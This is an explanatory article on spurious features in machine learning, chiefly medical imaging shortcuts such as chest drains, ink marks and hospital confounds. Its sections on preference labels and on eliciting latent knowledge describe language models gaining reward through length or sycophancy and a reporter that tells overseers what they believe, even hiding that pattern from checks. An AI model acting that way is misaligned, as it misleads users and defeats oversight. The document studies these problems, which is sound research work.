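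| | CelebA (blond hair) | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed flips (10%) | 88.1% → 63.1% | 86.7% → 61.4% |
| Fresh flips (20% on CelebA, 10% on Waterbirds) | 53.2% → 66.9% | 52.3% → 58.2% |

Fresh flips probably work differently. Over many passes, flipping 20% of labels afresh on each pass has the same average effect as a soft label of 0.8 for the recorded class, so the loss is lowest at a score of ln 4 = 1.39. A network can't gain by memorising a flip because the flip will be gone on the next pass.

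Capping the scores also helps the model rely on the border instead of the ruler in the two-weight example. With hard labels, the ruler's share of the score shrank extremely slowly. When the target score is 1.39, the weights (1.39, 0) give every lesion exactly the right score, so training can reach them and stop. The penalty on large scores that improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA in the previous section may have worked similarly.

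However, part of the contrast in the table comes from the experiments' different starting points. Qiao and Low gave all four groups equal weight, so their networks already relied much less on the spurious feature before noise was added. Seo and colleagues balanced only the classes, which left more reliance to remove. With noise added, the two experiments' results were within four points of each other on both datasets.

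Other results from the same papers suggest that the starting points are only part of the explanation. Seo and colleagues also added fresh noise to Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 77.6% to 84.0%, so fresh noise can help a model that starts well. On Waterbirds, though, accuracy fell slightly, from 72.4% to 70.6%. Qiao and Low found that fixed noise lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 65.4% on a less balanced version of CelebA.

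The difference between fixed and fresh noise probably explains part of the disagreement. Measuring how much would require training the same network twice on the same data at the same noise rate, drawing the label flips once in one run and redrawing them for every batch in the other. Fresh noise also helps less when there is too much of it. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 66.9% with 20% of labels flipped but 60.6% with 40%.

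An expert's mistakes stay the same on every training pass, so the effect of deliberately adding fresh noise on each pass does not justify careless labelling. Drawing a new expert's vote on each pass, as in the experiment described earlier, might have a similar effect to adding fresh noise, but that experiment did not measure reliance on spurious features.

### Errors concentrated in rare groups

Labelling errors may also be most common in the cases that could train the model to ignore the spurious feature. In the earlier example of 1,000 chest scans, the metal marker appears on 480 of the 500 diseased scans and 20 of the 500 healthy ones. Suppose that doctors miss the disease on 12 of the 20 diseased scans without a marker, perhaps because those patients seem less ill, and make no other mistakes.

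Only 1.2% of the labels are wrong, but a model that uses the marker alone now matches 972 of the 1,000 labels, up from 960. A model that requires a marker as well as signs of disease matches 992, more than the 988 matched by a model that diagnoses every scan correctly. If the test labels contain the same errors, it will also score higher than the correct model on the test. If the 12 errors had fallen at random among all the scans, the marker-only model would have matched about 949 labels, down from 960.

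Jo and colleagues tested such errors on Waterbirds by flipping labels only for birds on the unusual background. An existing method, KNN-RAD, corrects labels by comparing each example with similar ones before retraining the network's last layer. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% with 10% of the rare groups' labels flipped to 7.5% with 60% flipped. Once most labels in a group are wrong, an example's neighbours are likely to be mislabelled too. On CelebA, where blond men were the only group affected, worst-group accuracy fell less, from 79.4% to 63.7%.

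Jo and colleagues' own method, POTER, still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA with 60% flipped. It weights each training image by how closely it resembles reference images with the same recorded label. If a landbird on land is mislabelled as a waterbird, it gets little weight because it looks unlike the reference waterbirds. With 30% of all Waterbirds labels flipped at random, POTER scored 85.3% and Group DRO scored 52.2%, so the noisy labels evidently still contained enough information to tell the birds apart. But the reference images need correct labels and known groups. A hospital whose doctors routinely miss disease on unmarked scans would have to get those labels from another source, such as biopsies.

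### Habits of the people who write the examples

In some datasets, annotators write the examples as well as label them. For SNLI, a large dataset for the language-inference task described earlier, crowdworkers received a premise and wrote one sentence that followed from it, one that might be true and one that contradicted it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on these sentences without the premises. A sentence alone doesn't show whether it follows from its premise, but the classifier still chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, it was right about 53% of the time.

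Workers had used shortcuts too, often writing contradictions by adding words such as "nobody" or "never", and neutral sentences by adding a purpose or a cause. They also seem to have produced some entailed sentences by deleting words, since 8.8% of entailed sentences contained only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became signs of entailment in the data.

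Full models, which saw the premises, also did much better on the sentences that the simple classifier got right. The best of three scored 93.4% on those and 72.7% on the rest. Part of this gap may be because the remaining sentences are harder for other reasons. The model had also learned more than the workers' habits, since 72.7% is still far above guessing.

These labels could all be correct. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the problem is the distribution of examples, and that deleting the easy ones can create a new problem. If a developer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word would then indicate one of the other two labels.

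Replacing the workers with language models hasn't removed the problem. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers that never see the premise also succeed on sentences written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences worked better on another's than on SNLI, so the models may write in similar ways. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that on SNLI, such a classifier is still most confident about contradictions, and that "not" and "nobody" are among its main clues.

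A model can also learn the habits of individual annotators. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets in which a few people had written many of the examples. Including the writer's identity with each question raised a model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 52.2% to 56.4%. A model could often identify the most productive writers from their text alone, with an F1 score of 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

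Geva and colleagues tested models on questions by OpenBookQA writers who were absent from the training data. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Results for new writers were mixed in CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, and in MultiNLI. To check whether some writers wrote harder examples, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of one writer's examples into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which difficulty alone wouldn't explain. It hardly changed in MultiNLI, which is far larger and less dominated by a few writers. They recommend testing models on writers whose examples are not in the training data.

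Radiologists don't produce the scans they outline, so a scan contains no trace of their style. But if each hospital's radiologist outlines only that hospital's scans, and one draws wider outlines than another, a network could recognise the scanner and learn to draw wide outlines for one hospital and narrow ones for the other. The hospital would then act as a spurious feature, and the outlines would contain errors that depend on the hospital.

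### Preference labels

Many developers of language models collect preference labels by having a person read two answers to a question and pick the better one. They use these labels to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The probability that a person picks answer A over answer B is usually modelled as 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores.

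If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores it ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 higher. Suppose the shorter answer is better by enough that people would choose it 55% of the time if length had no effect. Its quality advantage is ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20, so the longer answer still scores higher if the two effects are additive. The language model can then gain reward by writing longer answers. Collecting more labels from the same people would make the estimate of this bias more precise but would not reduce the bias.

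Experiments from 2023 found signs of such biases. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues showed that a reward based only on length could reproduce most of the improvement from preference training in their experiments. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. These results may not hold for current models or labelling instructions. A longer answer may also contain something the reader needs, so length is not always a spurious feature.

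### Predicting what the labeller will say

The labeller's own opinion is an even more general spurious feature. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary vault that protects a diamond to explain the problem. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. A second model, called the reporter, uses the first model's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People watch the videos and provide the right answers as labels.

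The reporter could learn to translate the first model's information into an honest answer, or to predict what a person watching the video would believe. Suppose people label 1,000 videos, and in 20 of them a thief fools them by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The honest reporter disagrees with 20 labels, while the reporter that predicts people's beliefs can match all 1,000, so training favours the second. Without the 20 mistakes, both reporters would fit the labels equally well. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the same argument to a language model that learns to give answers its questioner believes.

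Labelling mistakes favour predicting the labeller only when the input makes the mistakes predictable, as when people fall for a hidden picture. Christiano and colleagues write that any human mistake has this effect, but that is too strong for random slips. If someone clicks the wrong button once in fifty videos, neither reporter can predict on which video it will happen. Careful labelling may remove these slips but leave the predictable mistakes that labellers share.

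One reply is that the honest answer may be easier to learn, because the first model already represents what happened and the reporter only has to translate it. Predicting a person's beliefs also requires a model of that person. However, if the first model's representation of the world is very complicated, translating it may be harder than imitating a person.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set aside labelling mistakes. They expect that developers could make mistakes rare enough to leave none in the training set, and that a method that worked reliably without mistakes would probably still work with a few. For practical use, they suggest training several reporters, some on a small set of extremely careful labels and others on labels from people likely to make different mistakes. Operators would treat a plan as suspect if any reporter indicated tampering.

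Christiano and colleagues also describe a check that needs no correct labels for the difficult cases. Suppose a certain kind of action has a 49% chance of hacking the camera and a 1% chance of protecting the diamond, but people think the two are equally likely. The diamond will look safe about half the time. In those cases, a reporter that predicts people's beliefs will report either a hacked camera (25% of all cases) or a protected diamond (another 25%), but almost never both. An honest reporter's answers would not have this negative correlation, so training could penalise the correlation. They warn that a dishonest reporter might learn to adjust its answers to hide the pattern.

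The Alignment Research Center invited other solutions and received 197, according to its *ELK prize results*. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers differ between two situations that look identical on camera. A reporter that predicts people's beliefs could pass this test by varying its answers at random among the possibilities a person would consider. The Center awarded prizes to 32 proposals but found a possible way for each main type to fail.

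These counterexamples show that a method could fail under unfavourable assumptions, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case, and thought a combination of imperfect methods might be enough for simpler systems.

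## Which spurious features have been found in models trained on expert labels?

The clinics with rulers and metal markers in the earlier sections are fictional, but researchers have found real models that rely on very similar features. Most of the evidence concerns classification, where a label such as "malignant" doesn't specify what in the image justifies it. Segmentation networks also learn shortcuts, even though a segmentation mask is far more detailed than a label and a ruler in the corner doesn't show where a tumour ends.

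### Calipers and text on ultrasound images

During a pregnancy scan, the sonographer freezes the picture and adds text and calipers, which are small markers that the machine uses to measure a distance. Training images often come from these marked pictures, but a program that highlights organs during a live scan has to work before the sonographer adds any marks.

Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, collected 3,775 third-trimester ultrasound images of the fetal head, abdomen or femur, or the mother's cervix. A doctor outlined 13 structures on them and an experienced expert checked the outlines. The researchers trained a U-Net on 80% of the images and tested it on two versions of a held-out 10%, one with the original marks and one with the marks removed by inpainting, which fills in the marked pixels to match their surroundings. The first two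 columns of figures show the network's Dice coefficient against the doctor's masks.

| View | Marks present | Marks removed | Agreement between masks before and after marking | Same, after training on images without marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.770 | 0.709 | 0.891 | 0.984 |
| Abdomen | 0.821 | 0.789 | 0.948 | 0.985 |
| Femur | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.915 | 0.954 |
| Cervix | 0.763 | 0.718 | 0.824 | 0.970 |

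Accuracy fell for all four views, but the inpainting itself might have caused the drop. It can leave smudges that were not in the training images, and these could make the masks less accurate even if the network did not rely on the calipers.

The last two columns report a test on unedited frames, which addresses this worry. Lin and colleagues used 110 screen recordings in which a sonographer froze the picture and then added the marks. The first and last frames of each recording therefore show the same ultrasound image, first without marks and then with them. A network that ignored the marks would draw the same mask on both frames, giving a Dice coefficient of 1 between the two masks. The averages were between 0.824 and 0.948, so the marks alone changed the output. The standard deviations were large (0.10 to 0.20), which suggests that many masks hardly changed while a few changed a lot.

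The recordings compare the network only with itself, so they don't show which of the two masks was better. The inpainting test compares the network with the doctor, and the two tests together are strong evidence that the network drew worse outlines without the marks. The cervix figures are less certain, as only ten recordings showed the cervix, and all the recordings came from one hospital.

Lin and colleagues suggest that a network trained to outline organs uses caliper marks to determine whether to outline a structure at all, or to narrow down where the structure is. Sonographers place calipers at the ends of whatever they are measuring, so the marks may also show part of the edge.

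The remedy was to inpaint the marks out of the training images too. A network trained on the inpainted images gave nearly the same mask before and after marking, so it was more stable, but the agreement figures don't measure whether its masks were also more accurate.

### The edge of the picture

Lin and colleagues found another shortcut that involves no marks at all. It arises from two ordinary choices, one by the people who take or crop the photographs and one by the people who build the network:

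1. Photographs of skin lesions usually have the lesion in the centre, so the experts' masks nearly always label pixels near the border as background.
2. A convolutional network computes the features of each pixel from a small window around it, say 3 by 3 pixels, with the same calculation everywhere. In the middle of the image, this gives the network no information about where the window is.
3. At the border, part of the window falls outside the image. Most software fills the missing places with zeros, which is called zero padding, so that the output mask has the same size as the photograph.
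4. Every further layer combines neighbouring windows, so the zeros influence a wider band. After ten layers with 3 by 3 windows, the band is ten pixels wide.
5. The network can therefore recognise pixels near the border by the zeros, and it lowers its loss by calling them background.

A test set from the same source can't reveal the problem, since its lesions are centred too. Lin and colleagues therefore cut each photograph in a public skin-lesion collection, ISIC 2017, into quarters and kept one at random, so that many lesions ran off the edge. Tested on such quarters, a U-Net trained on whole photographs was less accurate further from the centre and labelled hardly any pixels at the border as lesion. A U-Net trained on quarters did about equally well everywhere. It had the advantage of training on the same kind of image as the test set, but that wouldn't easily explain why the first network's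 errors grew towards the edges.

Randomly cropping the training images removes the link between the border and the background, and it takes almost no extra work. Padding with a mirror image of the photograph instead of zeros would probably help less, because a network could still learn to recognise the mirrored strip. Lin and colleagues show that masks are also concentrated near the centre in well-known collections of lung nodules, brain tumours and prostates. They suspect that the shortcut affects scores in segmentation competitions, but they didn't test this.

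Such remedies don't always help. In *Optimization in Sparse 2D to Dense 3D Weakly Supervised Learning*, Hoareau, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with scans of 12 spinal cords, always centred, and worried that a network would learn only that grey matter lies in the middle. Strong rotations and distortions of the training images, together with soft labels at the edges of structures, raised the Dice coefficient for white-matter lesions by more than 0.11 in a network that handled one slice at a time. The same techniques made no difference to a three-dimensional network trained on the first network's output, or made it worse. The first network's gain doesn't prove that it had relied on position, because with only 374 labelled slices for training, any extra variety might have helped.

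### Right outline, wrong class

In both of Lin and colleagues' cases, the shortcut damaged the outline. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that leaves the outline nearly intact. The network traces a dog well but labels its pixels "cat" because the dog is indoors.

The study adapted Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, by giving the network a mask of each bird along with its type. One training set had equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. The other had the same number of images, but 95% of the birds appeared on their usual background. A second pair of training sets used real photographs of cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors. All the test sets were balanced. The table shows how a U-Net with a ResNet-50 encoder, trained with cross-entropy loss, classified the pixels that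 belonged to an animal.

| Animals | Training images on the usual background | Right class | Wrong class | Called background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 50% | 91.6% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Birds | 95% | 83.4% | 12.6% | 4.0% |
| Cats and dogs | 50% | 80.6% | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| Cats and dogs | 95% | 77.4% | 11.6% | 10.9% |

In most of the new errors on birds, the network assigned the wrong class. It missed only slightly more of each bird than before. Half of the test birds were on their usual background, so the figures understate the effect on birds on an unusual background. If all the additional class errors were on those birds, their class error rate rose by about 14 percentage points.

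The results for cats and dogs are weaker. Achara and colleagues tried two encoders with four training methods. As the link grew stronger, the overall share of pixels given the wrong class rose in six of the eight combinations and fell in two, although they report that class errors in the unusual groups rose consistently. These networks had only 1,668 training photographs, so chance may account for some of the differences. A stronger encoder reduced the errors. With cross-entropy and a link of 95%, it gave the wrong class to 3.3% of the animals' pixels, compared with 11.6% for ResNet-50.

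Even with the background replaced by a uniform colour at test time, networks trained with the strong link still tended to confuse the classes more often than those trained on balanced data, most clearly for birds. They had apparently learned less about the birds themselves, as one would expect if they had relied mostly on the background during training. Two existing remedies, Group DRO and a method that pastes pieces of other backgrounds into the training images, did little for the ResNet-50 network. Each left 11.7% of bird pixels in the wrong class.

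A standard score such as the Dice coefficient for each class would fall in these cases, but it would also fall if the network had missed half of the bird. Achara and colleagues therefore recommend counting the two kinds of error separately. They also found that class errors occurred mostly in images where the network's probabilities were split almost evenly between the two classes, so a user could send those images to a person. But with the strong link, some errors also appeared in images where the network was less uncertain. None of this has been shown on medical scans, where an organ's surroundings vary much less than a bird's.

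### Chest drains

The best-documented shortcut in medical classification is the use of chest drains to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on X-rays. In pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A drain therefore predicts the label "pneumothorax" very well, but only for patients who have already been diagnosed.

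*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them.

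The researchers measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The patients without a drain were untreated, so their lives may depend on the diagnosis, but the overall AUC did not show how much worse the network did on them.

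Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the test with networks trained on a different collection, CheXpert. They kept the number of X-rays without pneumothorax the same, none of which showed a drain, and varied only the share of pneumothorax cases that had one. With 24,000 training images, the AUC was 0.85 when every pneumothorax case had a drain and 0.77 when none did. On the NIH images, from a different hospital, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66. The gap appeared in both collections, although two students without medical training had labelled the drains in CheXpert and a radiologist had labelled those in the NIH images.

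A network that ignored drains might still do better on patients who have them, because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax than a small one, and a large one is easier to see. Two later results suggest that size isn't the full explanation. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* sorted cases by size and found that a well-known network, CheXNet, did poorly on those without drains in every size group. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that, among X-rays labelled negative for pneumothorax, networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to those with drains. Size can't explain that difference, although a few of these patients may have had a small remaining pneumothorax that the label missed.

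All these networks had learned something besides the drain, since an AUC of 0.77 without drains is well above guessing.

### Ink and rulers

Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a lesion that worries them, so ink is a sign of the doctor's suspicion. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested how violet surgical ink affected a melanoma network, using three sets of images of 130 lesions each. The network was already approved as a medical device in Europe.

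Ink markings on the skin raised a network's melanoma scores. As a result, the network classified significantly more harmless moles as melanoma, according to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019). A clinic that used such a network on marked skin would probably remove more harmless moles. Lin and colleagues also list rulers, which doctors use to measure suspicious lesions, among the known shortcuts of this kind.

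The experiment tested one network on 130 lesions, so it can't show how common the fault was, even in 2019. It shows that ink affects the output, but not why. The likely cause is that ink appeared more often beside melanomas in the training images, but confirming this would require counting the marks in those images.

### The hospital and the scanner

Differences between hospitals can be much harder to spot than a drain or an ink mark, and they affect every image. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the NIH, and kept images from Indiana University as an outside test. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

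| Test images | AUC of the network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the two hospitals together than on either alone because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from the NIH. When the test compares a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy patient from the NIH, recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues calculated that sorting the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

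A separate network trained only to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the test images from both hospitals. The images therefore contained that information, but this doesn't show that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues put together new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well on Indiana's images as on new images from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the AUC rose on the training hospitals' images but didn't improve on Indiana's. The researchers had changed only how the cases were distributed between the hospitals, so this is good evidence that the network had learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia.

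However, Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUC ran from 0.745 to 0.885. The label "pneumonia" may also have meant slightly different things at different hospitals, because software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports for Mount Sinai and the NIH, while people extracted them for Indiana.

Training on both hospitals also did not clearly harm the results in Indiana. Networks trained on one hospital alone reached 0.725 and 0.756 there, below the combined network's 0.815, though the confidence intervals overlap. The clearest problem was that a test on the two training hospitals would have led the developers to expect 0.93.

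### Age, race and body fat

A patient's age, sex or race can also become a shortcut if the disease is more common in one group of the training data. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most early published studies on detecting COVID-19 from X-rays took their images without COVID-19 from a collection of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were adults. A network could score very well on such data by recognising a child's chest, though this doesn't prove that any particular network did so.

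Segmentation of hearts on MRI scans provides more direct evidence. Its accuracy differed between racial groups, and Achara and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues that traced at least part of this difference to the groups having different amounts of fat under the skin. This fat lies outside the heart, so a person outlining the heart would not need to consider it.

A model can be less accurate for some groups of patients without relying on a shortcut. A disease may be harder to see in older patients, who often have several conditions at once, or the training data may include too few patients from a group. Networks can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray when experts can't, but a network may encode this information without using it for a diagnosis.

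### Large pretrained models

The networks in the older studies usually learned one task from one or two collections. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images and adaptable to many tasks. These models need fewer expert labels and are usually more accurate. But *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) argues that they don't solve the problem of shortcuts, and most tests from 2025 and 2026 support this.

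In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models that had learned to match X-rays with text such as radiologists' reports. Such a model can diagnose pneumothorax without further labels by comparing an X-ray with two short phrases, one naming the disease and one stating that there are no findings, and choosing the closer match. Five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher when the pneumothorax cases had chest drains, on a measure for rare diseases where guessing gives 0 and perfect performance gives 1.

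The sixth model, CXR-CLIP, is a poor example of robustness because it seems to have barely detected pneumothorax, with an AUC of 0.45 on another collection. Training on reports may not prevent this shortcut, since radiologists often mention the drain and the pneumothorax together.

In the same study, Sourget and colleagues had more reassuring results on patient characteristics. Accuracy differed between age groups, but the differences between the sexes and between racial groups were mostly small. The exception was Asian patients, though too few of them had each disease for a reliable estimate. A small network could predict a patient's sex from the models' internal features with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.97, so the models evidently represented sex, but it made little difference to their diagnoses.

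Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at MedCLIP, one of the six, in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They left its image network unchanged and trained simple classifiers on the network's features to recognise pneumothorax. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a far smaller gap than the one from 2019.

They split their test counts by whether a drain is present, both for X-rays with pneumothorax and for those without it. If they calculated the AUC separately for X-rays with drains and X-rays without, the drain couldn't help distinguish patients with pneumothorax from the others in either group. A model could then rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap, so the small gap isn't evidence of progress.

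The drain labels are also doubtful. People labelled the X-rays with pneumothorax, but a network labelled the rest. It marked 10,494 of the 22,931 test X-rays without pneumothorax (46%) as showing a drain, which seems far too many. Pedersen and colleagues also found three X-rays on which it had missed a drain.

They also looked for scanner shortcuts in a Spanish collection. The pattern of confidence across the network's layers showed no sign of a shortcut for enlarged hearts. There were hints of one for pneumothorax, but one of the two scanners supplied only four positive test cases.

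Some newer segmentation models outline whatever a user names in a text prompt, and they can rely too heavily on the prompt. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) cites benchmarks in which models often drew a mask even after researchers had edited the image to remove the named object. In the models' training data, the image presumably almost always contained the object named in the prompt.

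The most systematic tests of large models come from pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so each medical centre's images have a recognisable look. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten foundation models using a robustness index. The index is based on the images that a model represents as most similar to a given image, and compares how many share its biology, such as the type of cancer, with how many share its medical centre. A value above 1 means that the model groups images more by biology than by medical centre. Only one of the ten models scored above 1, and it did so by a small margin.

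*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) emphasises that the presence of hospital information in a model's features doesn't prove that a diagnosis depends on it. The study of ten models also examined the mistakes of cancer classifiers built on these features. The classifiers tended to confuse an image with images of other cancers from the same centre, as one would expect if they relied partly on how that centre's images look.

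In a larger comparison, Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models on 99,392 small tissue images from 34 centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that no model was fully robust. Standardising stain colours and correcting the features for each centre did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres.

Scale seems to help somewhat, as models trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.692). But the developers who collect the most images probably also draw on more laboratories and use newer training methods, so the correlation can't show how much of the improvement comes from size. A million more slides from one laboratory would add tissue but no new stains or scanners, and might leave the model just as dependent on how that laboratory's slides look.

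## Is a predictive feature spurious if no expert can name it?

A radiologist who learns that a model relies on chest drains can reject that rule at once, because she knows what a drain is and why it is there. She can't do this with a pattern that nobody can see or describe. Such a pattern may look like a fault even when it belongs to the intended rule. Some features that people can interpret belong to that rule and some don't, and the same is true of features that people can't interpret.

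| | Belongs to the intended rule | Does not belong |
|---|---|---|
| People can name it | The irregular border of a malignant lesion | A chest drain, when the task is to detect a collapsed lung |
| Nobody can name it | A pattern in the knee joint on an X-ray that predicts how much pain the patient feels | A pattern on a chest X-ray that reveals the patient's race, when the task is to detect a disease |

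*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes the prediction of pain from knee X-rays as a discovery of previously unknown associations.

Whether an unnamed feature is spurious depends on how people state the intended rule. If dermatologists want a model to judge lesions by their borders, any other feature is spurious, whether or not it has a name. If they want the model to predict what a biopsy would find, any effect of the cancer could belong to the rule, including one that no dermatologist has noticed.

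### Training on labels that look wrong

An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but in a way that makes a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that such changes often work by altering features that really predict the label.

Let y be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let f(x) be the strength of some feature in image x. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is above zero on average. It is also robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the most damaging unnoticeable change to every image. Suppose f is 1 for every dog and −1 for every cat. If an unnoticeable change can shift f by at most 0.3, the worst-case average is 0.7, so the feature is robust. If it can shift f by as much as 3, the worst-case average is −2, so the feature is non-robust. Nothing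 in ordinary training favours the robust feature, since both reduce the loss.

To test whether networks use non-robust features, the researchers built a training set in which only those features pointed to the right answer:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. They chose a target class for each training photograph. In one version they chose it at random. In another, each class had a fixed target, so that every dog might get the target "cat".
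3. They changed the pixels very slightly, until the network classified the photograph as the target class.
4. They labelled the photograph with the target class. To a person, the photograph still showed a dog and the label "cat" looked like a mistake.
5. They trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with broader classes. The table shows accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

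| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for fixed targets is lower but more striking, because a network that relies on visible features will call a normal dog a cat if every dog in its training set is labelled "cat". The new network could only get normal dogs right by using the faint patterns that the alterations had added to other photographs labelled "dog".

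Patterns that people can't see can therefore predict the correct label on new photographs. But the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, and a spurious feature such as a ruler also predicts the label on new photographs from the same clinic. So the experiment doesn't show that the patterns would work elsewhere.

### Replies and refinements

Small alterations can also strengthen visible features a little. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the altered photographs using only robust features. It scored 23.5% with random targets, so visible features may explain part of the 63.3%. With fixed targets it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so this objection doesn't apply to the more striking fixed-target result.

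*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from unaltered photographs with wrong labels. Wallace trained a network briefly and collected the 18,768 training photographs that it got wrong. He then trained a new network on only these photographs, using the first network's wrong answers as labels, and it classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly. Wallace concluded that the new network was partly copying the old one. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that copying can only work if the copied features are useful. For example, a network that has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs may call a horse on grass a frog, and a second network can learn the same association from that mistake.

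Other adversarial examples contain no useful feature. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered photographs so that they fooled one network but ten others still classified them correctly. These alterations fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard ones. When he repeated the experiment with fixed targets, accuracy on normal photographs was 2.5% with his alterations and 23.7% with standard ones. Even with standard alterations, the network gave the shifted label more often (40.4%) than the correct one, so visible features still influenced it heavily. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that some adversarial examples are quirks of a single network and wrote that they had never meant to deny it.

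Another explanation for many of these weaknesses is that a network's internal features overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that a ResNet-18 has only 512 numbers to represent the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so its features have to overlap. An attacker can then change many unrelated features slightly to produce a large combined effect on the class under attack. Experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggest that this overlap is at least one cause of adversarial examples. A network's sensitivity to an invisible change is therefore weak evidence that it relies on an invisible feature of the data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes another possibility, that non-robust features respond to small patterns that usually accompany larger, recognisable ones.

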